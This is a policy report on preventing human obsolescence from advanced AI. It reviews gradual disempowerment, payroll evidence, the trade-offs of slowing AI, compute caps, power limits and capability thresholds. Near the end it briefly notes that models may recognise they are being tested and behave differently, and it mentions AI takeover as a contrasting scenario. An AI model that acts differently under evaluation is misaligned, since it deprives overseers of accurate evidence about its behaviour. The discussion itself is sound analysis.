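# Policies to slow or govern advanced AI so that people do not become obsolete

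## What is human obsolescence, and where could policy act?

Human obsolescence is a possible future condition in which AI can do nearly everything that institutions need people for, at lower cost, so that those institutions no longer depend on people. Lost wages are only part of the worry. People whose work others need can withhold it, and that power has helped them win pay, votes and some protection from their rulers. If nobody needed their work, going on strike would no longer give them leverage.

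Obsolescence differs from unemployment. In a deep recession a tenth of the workforce may have no job, but employers, treasuries and armies still depend on the other nine tenths and expect to want the rest back. Obsolescence could even coexist with full employment, if law or sentiment kept people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply. It also differs from an AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes control against its developers' wishes, and from misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. A takeover requires a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Obsolescence requires neither such a failure nor a person who intends harm, because it can happen when firms and ministries replace workers with AI systems that do exactly what they were bought to do.

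Two recent papers help clarify what human obsolescence means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose this ability without any AI gaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates permanent disempowerment from extinction and from the collapse of civilisation, since humanity might survive and even prosper with no realistic way of recovering its influence. It adds that handing over decisions is not in itself disempowerment, as long as people keep the practical means to take them back.

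### Why it matters to be needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI revolt. The paper argues that these institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. There is also an implicit tie, because institutions run on human labour and thought and so have to keep people alive, reasonably educated and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit tie matters more than explicit control, and that it goes unnoticed because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

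In the American economy, pay for labour has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People earn money by producing things, and their spending influences what firms produce. If AI does the producing, workers will no longer receive most of the income, and they will have less say over production.

The state depends on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and compliance with the law. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in tracing mass schooling and wider political rights partly to that dependence. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order to shoot, and automated police would remove that check. Countries that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes partly show what happens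 when a government needs its citizens less.

The tie is looser for culture. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a creed that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, spread and respond to cultural material, a creed can survive even if it ruins the people who believe it.

People can become obsolete without anyone wishing them ill. A company that requires human sign-off loses business to companies that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Payroll taxes and minimum wages add to the pressure because they apply to people but not to software. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI replace people sooner.

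Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the resulting loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than now, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms.

| | What ties it to people now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour and spending | People grow richer but direct a shrinking share of resources | AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and materials |
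| Culture | Ideas need human carriers | Human art flourishes at the margin of a mostly AI-made culture | Culture passes beyond human understanding or works against human interests |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials, consent | Elections continue while AI systems draft and carry out most policy | Government disregards its citizens and rules through laws they cannot follow |

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but pressure among the three can run in any direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both law and public attitudes. A remedy can also move a weakness from one area to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it repairs the economic loss, but its citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. It is probably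 the paper's most useful idea for comparing policies, because anyone who uses it has to consider how a remedy in one area affects the other two.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a shorter argument. It argues that human leverage over AI comes from AI's dependence on what people supply and from the losses people can impose on it if bargaining fails. As AI becomes more capable, people no longer have enough of either kind of leverage. A good relationship then depends on alignment alone, which lasts only while someone reliably sanctions misaligned systems. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about alignment. They hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, because an AI system that faithfully serves a company also acts on the pressures that company faces.

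### The technology in brief

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of text (token), and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of tokens. Further rounds reward answers that people prefer or that solve a set task. The developer can then run as many copies of the model at once as its chips allow. Adding a copy takes only more hardware, which makes a model economically different from a human expert such as a surgeon, who takes many years to train.

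Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips needed for training at this scale are expensive and easy to notice, which makes compute an attractive target for regulation.

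Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model, makes a fixed limit on compute less effective over time. If methods doubled in efficiency every year (an illustrative rate), the model above would need only 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations two years later. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, could speed up this progress. In its full form, no human takes part. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, though people still direct the work.

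### How far replacement has gone

In one survey, the share of American adults who used language models in their jobs had reached 46% by the summer of 2025, according to other researchers' work cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper's own study is the best-known attempt to distinguish AI use from the replacement of workers. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the highly exposed occupations had a 16% relative fall in employment, while more experienced workers did not. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of assisting the person who does them, and it affected the number of jobs more than pay.

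Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised the paper in August 2026 with data through June. They estimated that employment of these young workers was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of less exposed people of the same age, and reported that the gap had widened steadily for a year. They also found no evidence of widespread job loss across the economy.

AI may not have caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported. The study partly addresses this objection by controlling for shocks to each firm as a whole, and its result holds when technology companies are excluded. Higher interest rates that reduce hiring equally throughout a firm cannot explain why one occupation there shrinks faster than another. But rates could still matter if firms cut exposed occupations first when money is tight.

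European evidence is mixed on whether AI disproportionately affects young workers. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) compares two studies. Germany's ifo Institute found that the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen from about 279,000 to 239,000 since the third quarter of 2022, or 14%, while total employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 1.8%. Eurofound, an EU agency, examined all 27 member states up to 2025 and found no disproportionate effect on the young. Young people's hiring rate fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9%, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell proportionally slightly more, from 10.2% to 8.9%. The studies may disagree partly because Eurofound used a wider age band, 15 to 29, and sorted occupations by how much workers in them actually use AI, whereas ifo sorted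 them by what AI could do.

French data suggest how both pictures could be true. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people fell more sharply in exposed occupations. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Firms may therefore be hiring fewer young people without dismissing existing staff.

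Few employers say they are replacing workers with AI. The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, and the Serbian outlet Kurir reported the results in *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*. Of the employers that use AI, 11% had cut staff over the previous year and 39% had added staff. Only 9% of those that cut staff said AI played the main role in the decision, or about 1% of all employers that use AI. The 39% does not show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to buy AI.

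On this evidence, people are nowhere near obsolete, but it is weaker evidence about the future. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do the last ones. Healthy employment in 2026 is consistent with that model, and also with the view that AI will turn out like earlier machines. A gap confined to beginners would be expected if firms had begun to stop investing in human skills, but it could also have more ordinary causes. Payroll data also can't show whether governments need their citizens less, which is the part of the thesis that has the largest stakes and has been measured least so far.

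### Doubts about the thesis

Comparative advantage is a standard economic reason to expect that people will always find work. Suppose an hour of AI time costs a dollar and yields either 100 reports or ten meals, while an hour of a person's time yields one report or one meal. The AI is better at both, but each meal it cooks means ten fewer reports, while each meal the person cooks means only one fewer, so it makes sense to leave some cooking to the person. The argument is sound, but the job it guarantees may not pay enough to live on. If more AI time is available at a dollar an hour, nobody will pay the person more than ten cents for that meal. Wages therefore depend heavily on whether chips and energy stay scarce enough to keep AI time expensive. Duvenaud adds that dealing with slow and unreliable humans is itself costly, which could make a fast automated business unwilling to involve them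 at any wage.

A stronger objection is that people would still own capital even if wages vanished, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts may happen. The notes argue that income would then go to human owners, whose AI systems could invest it for them, and that governments could tax the AI systems' earnings. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would also learn that they were going to lose power while they could still prevent it, and would have strong reason to do so. The notes estimate that the disempowerment of all humans even with alignment solved is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

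Owners have lost their position before, though. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, which held the land and the political connections but still missed most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also cites kings who became figureheads, but this parallel is weaker because one English king was executed and another deposed in the process, which looks more like defeat than a gradual loss of power. Someone who loses her savings today can also go back to work, whereas someone who lives wholly on capital in an automated economy can rely only on the state's willingness to enforce her claim. Truthful advisers could warn people, but a warning does not make rivals agree, and Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI capable of organising effective protest. He concedes that he cannot decisively explain why people could not go on collecting some small rent forever.

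*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no value, and expects power to concentrate among a small number of owners, executives and officials. Everyone else would then be obsolete. The remaining dispute is only whether those few would eventually lose power too, and policy for everyone else does not have to wait until that is settled.

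Voting is one possible safeguard against human obsolescence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, notes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will keep these powers formally, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while AI systems write and administer the laws and rulers have little to fear from discontent. Voting is most effective while people also have other forms of leverage, which is a reason for voters to act early.

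Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios from a sociological perspective. He argues that they treat technology as the driver and people as onlookers. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline, such as unions, protest movements, political backlash and open conflict. He says they also assume much the same course everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and are likely to diverge. He is right that conflict is neglected, since Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt and suppose that AI-equipped security forces could contain it. He slightly overstates the omission of feedback, because they do consider checks between institutions and explain why these might fail. He also grants that the machine-breakers of the nineteenth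 century often had only a short-lived direct effect. His critique gives good grounds to doubt that the decline would be smooth, uniform or inevitable, but less reason to think that resistance would succeed. If the future could take several courses, as he describes, policy is one of the things that determines which it takes.

### Where policy can act

Policy can act on the speed of development. Limits on training compute, pauses and slower release schedules all put off the day when AI can do most of what people do. Delay gives institutions time to adapt, but it only postpones obsolescence if they don't use that time.

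Policy can also influence what kind of AI companies build. A government might forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or favour systems that assist workers over systems that replace them. The American payroll data give some support to the second idea, because job losses among young workers were mainly in occupations where AI automates work.

Third, policy can limit the roles that AI may take. The law can require a human judge, doctor or commanding officer, and it can bar AI systems from owning assets. Such rules keep people necessary by law. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more valuable the AI use a rule forbids, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that gives up AI's benefits on its own may fall behind others.

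The last is who holds income and power once people are no longer needed. Measures here include taxes on AI revenue, broad ownership of capital and stronger democratic institutions. Of the four kinds of measure, only these could still help if AI ended up doing nearly everything. They are also the clearest case of the shifted burden, because a citizen whose whole income is a payment from the state needs some power over the state that does not depend on her work.

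## Would slower progress reduce the risk, and at what cost?

The argument for slowing AI has four premises:

1. Workers and institutions adapt at a limited rate.
2. AI can replace people faster than that.
3. Slower development narrows the gap.
4. Governments, firms and workers will use the extra time to adapt.

There is good reason to think adaptation is slow, but it is less clear that AI will advance faster than people can adapt. The idea that anyone would make good use of the time gained by slowing AI rests mostly on hope.

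### How fast people adapt, and how fast AI replaces them

People who lose a job usually look first for a similar one, but *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) finds that occupations exposed to AI cluster together. A bookkeeper's nearest alternatives, for example, may be clerical jobs that the same software can do. The paper includes a scenario in which AI spreads by 2030 as widely as earlier automation did. It concludes that clustering limits how much workers can avoid the harm by changing occupation, in the long run as well as the short. The extra time gained from slower progress would therefore help these workers less than one might expect.

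Legislatures are slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. The comparison is a little unfair, since governments paid out pandemic relief within weeks in 2020. But sending people money is much quicker than rebuilding a tax system that depends on their wages.

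Amodei also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Even so, a capable model replaces nobody until a firm reorganises its work around it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists the obstacles: someone has to check the output, accept liability for mistakes and fit the system into existing work. The paper cites a 2025 field study in which experienced programmers were slower with AI tools than without them, although the tools have improved a great deal since.

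*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect automation to slow down. In its model, AI takes over tasks as data accumulates, and each addition to the data helps less than the last. Machines may eventually do everything, but the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly. In the paper's long-run simulation, however, automation rises steeply and tapers off only when machines already do about 95% of tasks, so the slowdown does little for people who have already lost their jobs.

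Payroll data so far show a gap for beginners but no widespread job loss, so AI has not yet changed work faster than most workers can adapt. People who support slowing AI to give workers more time to adapt are therefore relying on a forecast.

### What delay does to a transition

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of jobs become replaceable and that 5% of the workforce can move to other work each year. If the change takes four years, 10% of the workforce loses its jobs each year, but only half of those people find new ones. At the end, 20% of the workforce is out of work, and it takes another four years for them all to find jobs. If the change takes ten years, only 4% lose their jobs each year, so all of them can move to other work.

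| Length of transition | Workforce losing jobs each year | Workforce out of work at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 10% | 20% |
| 6 years | 6.7% | 10% |
| 8 years | 5% | none |
| 10 years | 4% | none |

Delay beyond eight years doesn't help these workers, so the example supports a moderate slowdown but not an indefinite one. The form of the delay also matters. A six-year pause followed by a four-year transition ends on the same date as a ten-year transition, but it leaves 20% out of work, the same share as a four-year transition with no pause. Workers could retrain during the pause, but few people leave a secure job because a machine might be able to do it in six years, and they would have to guess which other jobs were safe. A slower transition therefore helps workers more than a pause that causes the same delay. Governments could make better use of a pause than workers could, because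 they can pass laws before anyone loses a job.

Slower progress in AI may not spread out the job losses, however. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms sometimes replace people gradually as AI improves. In other cases, an industry keeps employing people until AI becomes the cheaper producer, then replaces them all at once. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) likewise concludes that organisations automate in jumps. If an industry behaves like this, slower progress delays the jump without making it smaller. Job losses across the economy could still be gradual, because industries would reach that point at different times. Both papers' results are theoretical.

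Some economists favour slowing automation for reasons that don't depend on AI being unusual. In a model by Beraja and Zorzi (2023), firms automate too fast because they put less weight on the early years than the workers they displace, who are shortest of money then. Slowing automation raises total consumption in those years. The best speed is considerably lower than the market's, even for a government that cares only about efficiency. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, find similar gains from temporary taxes on trade and technology. Their formulas account for the risk that people under less pressure to change jobs will try less hard to do so.

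Slowing progress may also cost little in some cases. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo point out that automating tasks that are barely worth automating adds little to productivity but still displaces workers.

These findings support slowing the adoption of automation, for instance with a tax. They give less support to limits on training new models, because firms could spend years finding new uses for the models they already have.

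The bigger limit of the example is its assumption that people can move to other work. If AI later learns those jobs too, the same people have to move again. If no human work stays valuable, a transition of ten or even fifty years only postpones obsolescence. People would keep their leverage for longer, though, and could use it to win rights or a share of ownership that did not depend on their work. But in the simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise until shortly before they collapse, so voters might see little reason to demand anything until they had little leverage left.

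### The overhang objection

A pause could be followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among forecasters and activists worried about AI, describes how this could happen after a six-month pause. During the pause, chips keep getting faster and cheaper, and researchers keep finding better methods, if slightly more slowly because they have fewer large models to test them on. When the pause ends, every company rushes to use this built-up progress, known as an overhang. People then lose the chance to find faults in weaker systems before they have to deal with much stronger ones.

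Suppose the computing power a company can afford and the efficiency of its training methods both double every year. The effective compute available for a training run would then quadruple each year. After a three-year pause, the first new model could have 64 times the effective compute of the last one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and adds that society would have missed the chance to adapt by living with weaker AI. Overhang therefore especially weakens the case for using delay to prevent obsolescence. If several years of progress arrived at once, a ten-year transition could shrink to four.

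The usual reply is that regulators can lift a cap in steps. With the numbers above, they could quadruple the limit on effective compute every six months. Because the technology would keep improving in the meantime, the cap would take three years to catch up with what developers could afford. Developers would pass through six intermediate steps, each giving people a chance to test the new models and get used to them.

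This reply seems right in principle. But it needs a regulator who can hold to the schedule when everyone knows a far stronger system is within reach, and it fails if rivals outside the cap don't wait. A cap on computing power alone would also allow progress through better methods. *Pause For Thought* probably overstates the build-up, though, when it assumes a pause would not slow hardware at all, since chipmakers invest based on expected sales. The objection is strong against a short pause that ends abruptly but weak against steady pacing, which lets much less build up.

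### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing, so each year of delay would mean more deaths. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This cut-off depends heavily on how much life people gain. If they gained only 20 years, it would be 33%.

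When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, delay becomes more attractive. Waiting costs lives but gives researchers time to make the launch safer. In the basic version of this model, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Roughly speaking, waiting makes sense as long as another year reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than a person's chance of dying in that year. The formula gives these delays:

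| Fall in risk each year | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages in the first column are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. Waiting is pointless if safety work is very slow, and it need not last long if the work is very fast. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general human-level work, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

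The choice of whom to count matters more than any of these numbers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive today, and its forum version opens with a warning that it leaves out other important factors. Bostrom notes in the paper that his earlier *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction and one also counts everyone who might live in future. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs launch risk against the other dangers humanity faces. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and observed that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. This is worrying if a few selfish actors choose the launch date.

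Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's narrow focus on people alive today and their own well-being. Many people care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. His point about consent is the strongest, because it holds even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right. Haggstrom is less fair in treating Bostrom's paper as a policy recommendation, since Bostrom says his models do not imply one and lists many ways a pause could backfire.

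In Bostrom's model, the launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a very long life. But people whom no institution needs might not receive the life-extending treatment. If only one person in ten received it and the rest kept their remaining 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years. A risk of up to 77% of killing everyone would therefore still pass Bostrom's test, although nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, but this is true only if they share in its benefits, and his paper leaves out most questions about who would benefit. The more likely people are to become obsolete, the less the daily death toll supports launching early.

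Delay also costs income. Suppose AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 5%. A two-year delay would then leave income almost 6% lower than it would otherwise have been, for as long as the faster growth lasted. If most of the extra income would have gone to the owners of AI, someone who lives on wages would give up much less by waiting.

### Time for alignment or time for society

Some people want to slow AI to give safety researchers more time, and others to give societies and governments time to adapt. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, so that the world could "buy time" if it needed to. Shivam quotes several of them in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Ethan Perez of Anthropic wrote that safety teams already have to sprint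 to prevent new risks every few months and will at some point need longer. Stephanie Chan of Google warned that AI may advance far more quickly than societies and governments can adapt.

Amodei mentions both, but most of his case is about alignment. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to the Indian Express, he would use the time for better-run operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable".

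Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones. That is reasonable for alignment but doesn't apply to social adaptation, because governments don't need advanced models to reform payroll taxes or broaden the ownership of capital. They could have worked on such reforms in the three years since. The obstacle in 2023 was political, since almost nobody had lost a job to AI and few voters were asking for these reforms.

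The two purposes therefore require delay at different times. Alignment researchers benefit most from a late pause, when they have powerful systems to study. *Pause For Thought* calls this a surgical pause, and Bostrom's advice is similar. A few months at that stage could be very useful for their research. Adaptation needs slower progress over many years, starting early, because a few months is far too short to rebuild a tax system, and people may already have lost much of their leverage by the time of a late pause.

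Successful alignment could even make people obsolete sooner. Customers are more willing to hand work to an AI system that reliably does what they ask, so time spent only on alignment could produce better replacements for workers without protecting workers any better. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that well-run operations and moderate caution will be enough to make more advanced AI safe. He grants, though, that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, "leaving the economic and social impacts". More time in the laboratory does least to address those impacts.

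Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model from November 2026 until January 2027 to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than a hundred others are to follow. These are sensible uses of the time for an AI company, but only governments can rewrite a tax code or give people new political rights, and a company's delay does not oblige them to act.

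A government could ease limits on AI only as its own reforms took effect. *Pause For Thought* describes a version of this, a pause that lasts until social and political preparations are complete. One danger is that such a pause might never end. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait. Tying the limits to reforms would also give AI companies a reason to lobby for the reforms, and give anyone who wanted to stop AI altogether a reason to obstruct them.

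## How can the pace of AI development be limited?

To ease limits on AI as its own reforms took effect, a government would need an adjustable limit based on something it could measure. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that the world could agree to hold the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. It gave no unit for that growth, but expected that tracking compute and energy use would help. In the July 2026 statement on pacing, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, the AI company employees who signed it warned that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

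The main options are to limit the computing power used to build a model, the abilities it may have, how soon it may help build its successor, or how far it may surpass people. Restrictions on data centres also slow development, though usually as a side effect.

### Caps on training compute

A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of operations, and algorithmic progress loosens it every year. If the cap is *C* and methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a developer who stays at the cap can train a model that would originally have taken

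*C* × *g*ᵗ

operations. This effective compute grows a hundredfold in ln 100 / ln *g* years, which is 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and 2.6 years if *g* is 6. To hold effective compute still, a regulator would have to divide the cap by *g* every year. The table does this for a cap of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in one proposed ban on superintelligence.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | Time until a fixed cap permits the equivalent of a run 100 times larger | Cap needed after three years to hold effective compute at 10²⁵ |
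|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 3.3 years | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10²² |

Nobody knows *g* precisely. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from the time of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, Amodei estimated that the cost of a model of given quality fell about fourfold a year, "give or take". Cheaper chips can also lower costs, so methods alone may have improved by less. OpenAI said the cost of a given level of intelligence fell much faster, about 40-fold a year, as Das reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (2025). But that figure is a poor guide to *g* because it measures the price of using AI, which also falls when developers transfer a large model's abilities to a small one or accept lower profit margins.

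*g* also varies with the test and the size of the model used to estimate it. Researchers compare how much compute an old and a new method need to reach the same score. *g* could rise as AI does more of the research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That finding covers every kind of improvement, not just efficiency, and Anthropic kept much of the evidence confidential. But if efficiency gains alone came twice as fast, any fixed cap would last half as long.

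Lowering the cap every year to keep pace with better methods creates a different problem, because the cap will certainly cover more and more people. A fast AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs about 1.3 × 10²² in a year. If *g* is 3, a cap that started at 10²⁵ would have to fall to roughly that level after six years, and if *g* is 6, after less than four. The regulator would then have to police anyone who ran a single chip for a year. This probably overstates the difficulty, since some new methods help only in large runs.

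A fixed cap can still limit the pace of AI progress. If developers would otherwise quadruple their training compute each year (an illustrative rate) and *g* is 3, effective compute grows twelvefold a year without the cap and threefold with it. Measured in doublings of effective compute, progress is a little under half as fast with the cap. This is close to the steady slowdown that helps workers most, and the regulator can achieve it without changing the cap.

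The larger weakness of capping the size of training runs is that AI can improve without bigger ones. Much of the progress in 2023–2025 came after the main training run on text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in the main run between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all the improvement came from later training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a cap on the main run alone would not have limited it.

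The law could also count the compute used in later training. This would matter because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, uses a great deal of compute. Dwarkesh explains why in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*: a model learning to predict text gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens and get only a signal of whether its answer was right. But a developer can split later training into many small runs, or train on text that another model wrote, and the regulator would have to decide which operations belong to which model.

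A cap on training compute does not cover the compute used to run a model. A developer can let a capped model reason for longer, or spend the money it would have used for training on running a million more copies. The cap therefore limits how capable one model can be, but not how much work AI does in total.

### Limits on data centres and power

Restrictions on buildings and electricity do limit total computation. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling, a 150-megawatt data centre can run 100,000 of them. At the chip speed above, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days of training. By refusing a larger power connection, a government would limit the largest training run possible at that site without needing a rule specific to AI.

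American restrictions on data centres in 2026 include local ballot measures and a pause on approvals in Texas. Such restrictions are a clumsy way to pace AI. Residents usually object to higher electricity bills, water use or noise, and a company can often meet those objections without slowing its research, such as by paying for its own power plant. If one county refuses a data centre, another may accept it for the tax revenue. A statewide pause is harder to avoid, but existing data centres keep running, and new ones take so long to build that the effect on training may come a year or two later. A power limit also loosens faster than a compute cap, because each generation of chips performs more operations per watt. If operations per watt grew 1.4-fold a year and *g* were 3, the effective compute available from a fixed power supply would grow 4.2-fold a year.

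For anyone worried about obsolescence, one advantage of power limits over training caps is that they can make AI more expensive to use. In the earlier example of comparative advantage, AI time at a dollar an hour limited a human cook's pay to ten cents a meal. If a shortage of data centres raised the price to 20 dollars an hour, the cook could charge up to two dollars a meal. More efficient models would erode this protection, and in the meantime everyone who uses AI for something valuable, such as reading medical scans, would pay higher prices.

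### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. When a model reaches a set level of ability, the developer must pause training or delay release until its safeguards are adequate for that level. For example, a rule might prohibit releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until the developer can protect it against theft and misuse. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the threshold sooner but doesn't make it less strict.

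The idea grew out of voluntary "if-then commitments" by AI companies. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) admitted that the commitments were often vague and thinly justified. He defended them as first attempts that companies could revise, since risk management as thorough as the nuclear industry's might take decades to develop.

Amodei wants to make thresholds legally binding. According to Diario TI, he prefers them to compute caps and would have a qualified agency set them, but he proposes no values. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint version, in which a developer whose model reached a threshold would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before proceeding.

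Limiting AI by capability is difficult because capability is hard to measure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, so a rule against training beyond a threshold requires repeated tests during training or a good forecast. Tests can also understate what a model can do. For example, a model that solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts seems well below a 50% threshold, but it has a 51% chance of solving the problem at least once in 14 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Whether it has crossed the threshold depends on how many attempts the tester allows, and a criminal with enough computing power could allow more.

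Tests also become less useful over time, because models soon score close to full marks and the tests can't distinguish between them. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which OpenAI expects to happen more often with its next models. thezvi points out that the major companies already test their models before release, and doubts that requiring them to do so would constrain them. The important part of Amodei's proposal seems to be giving regulators the power to block a model.

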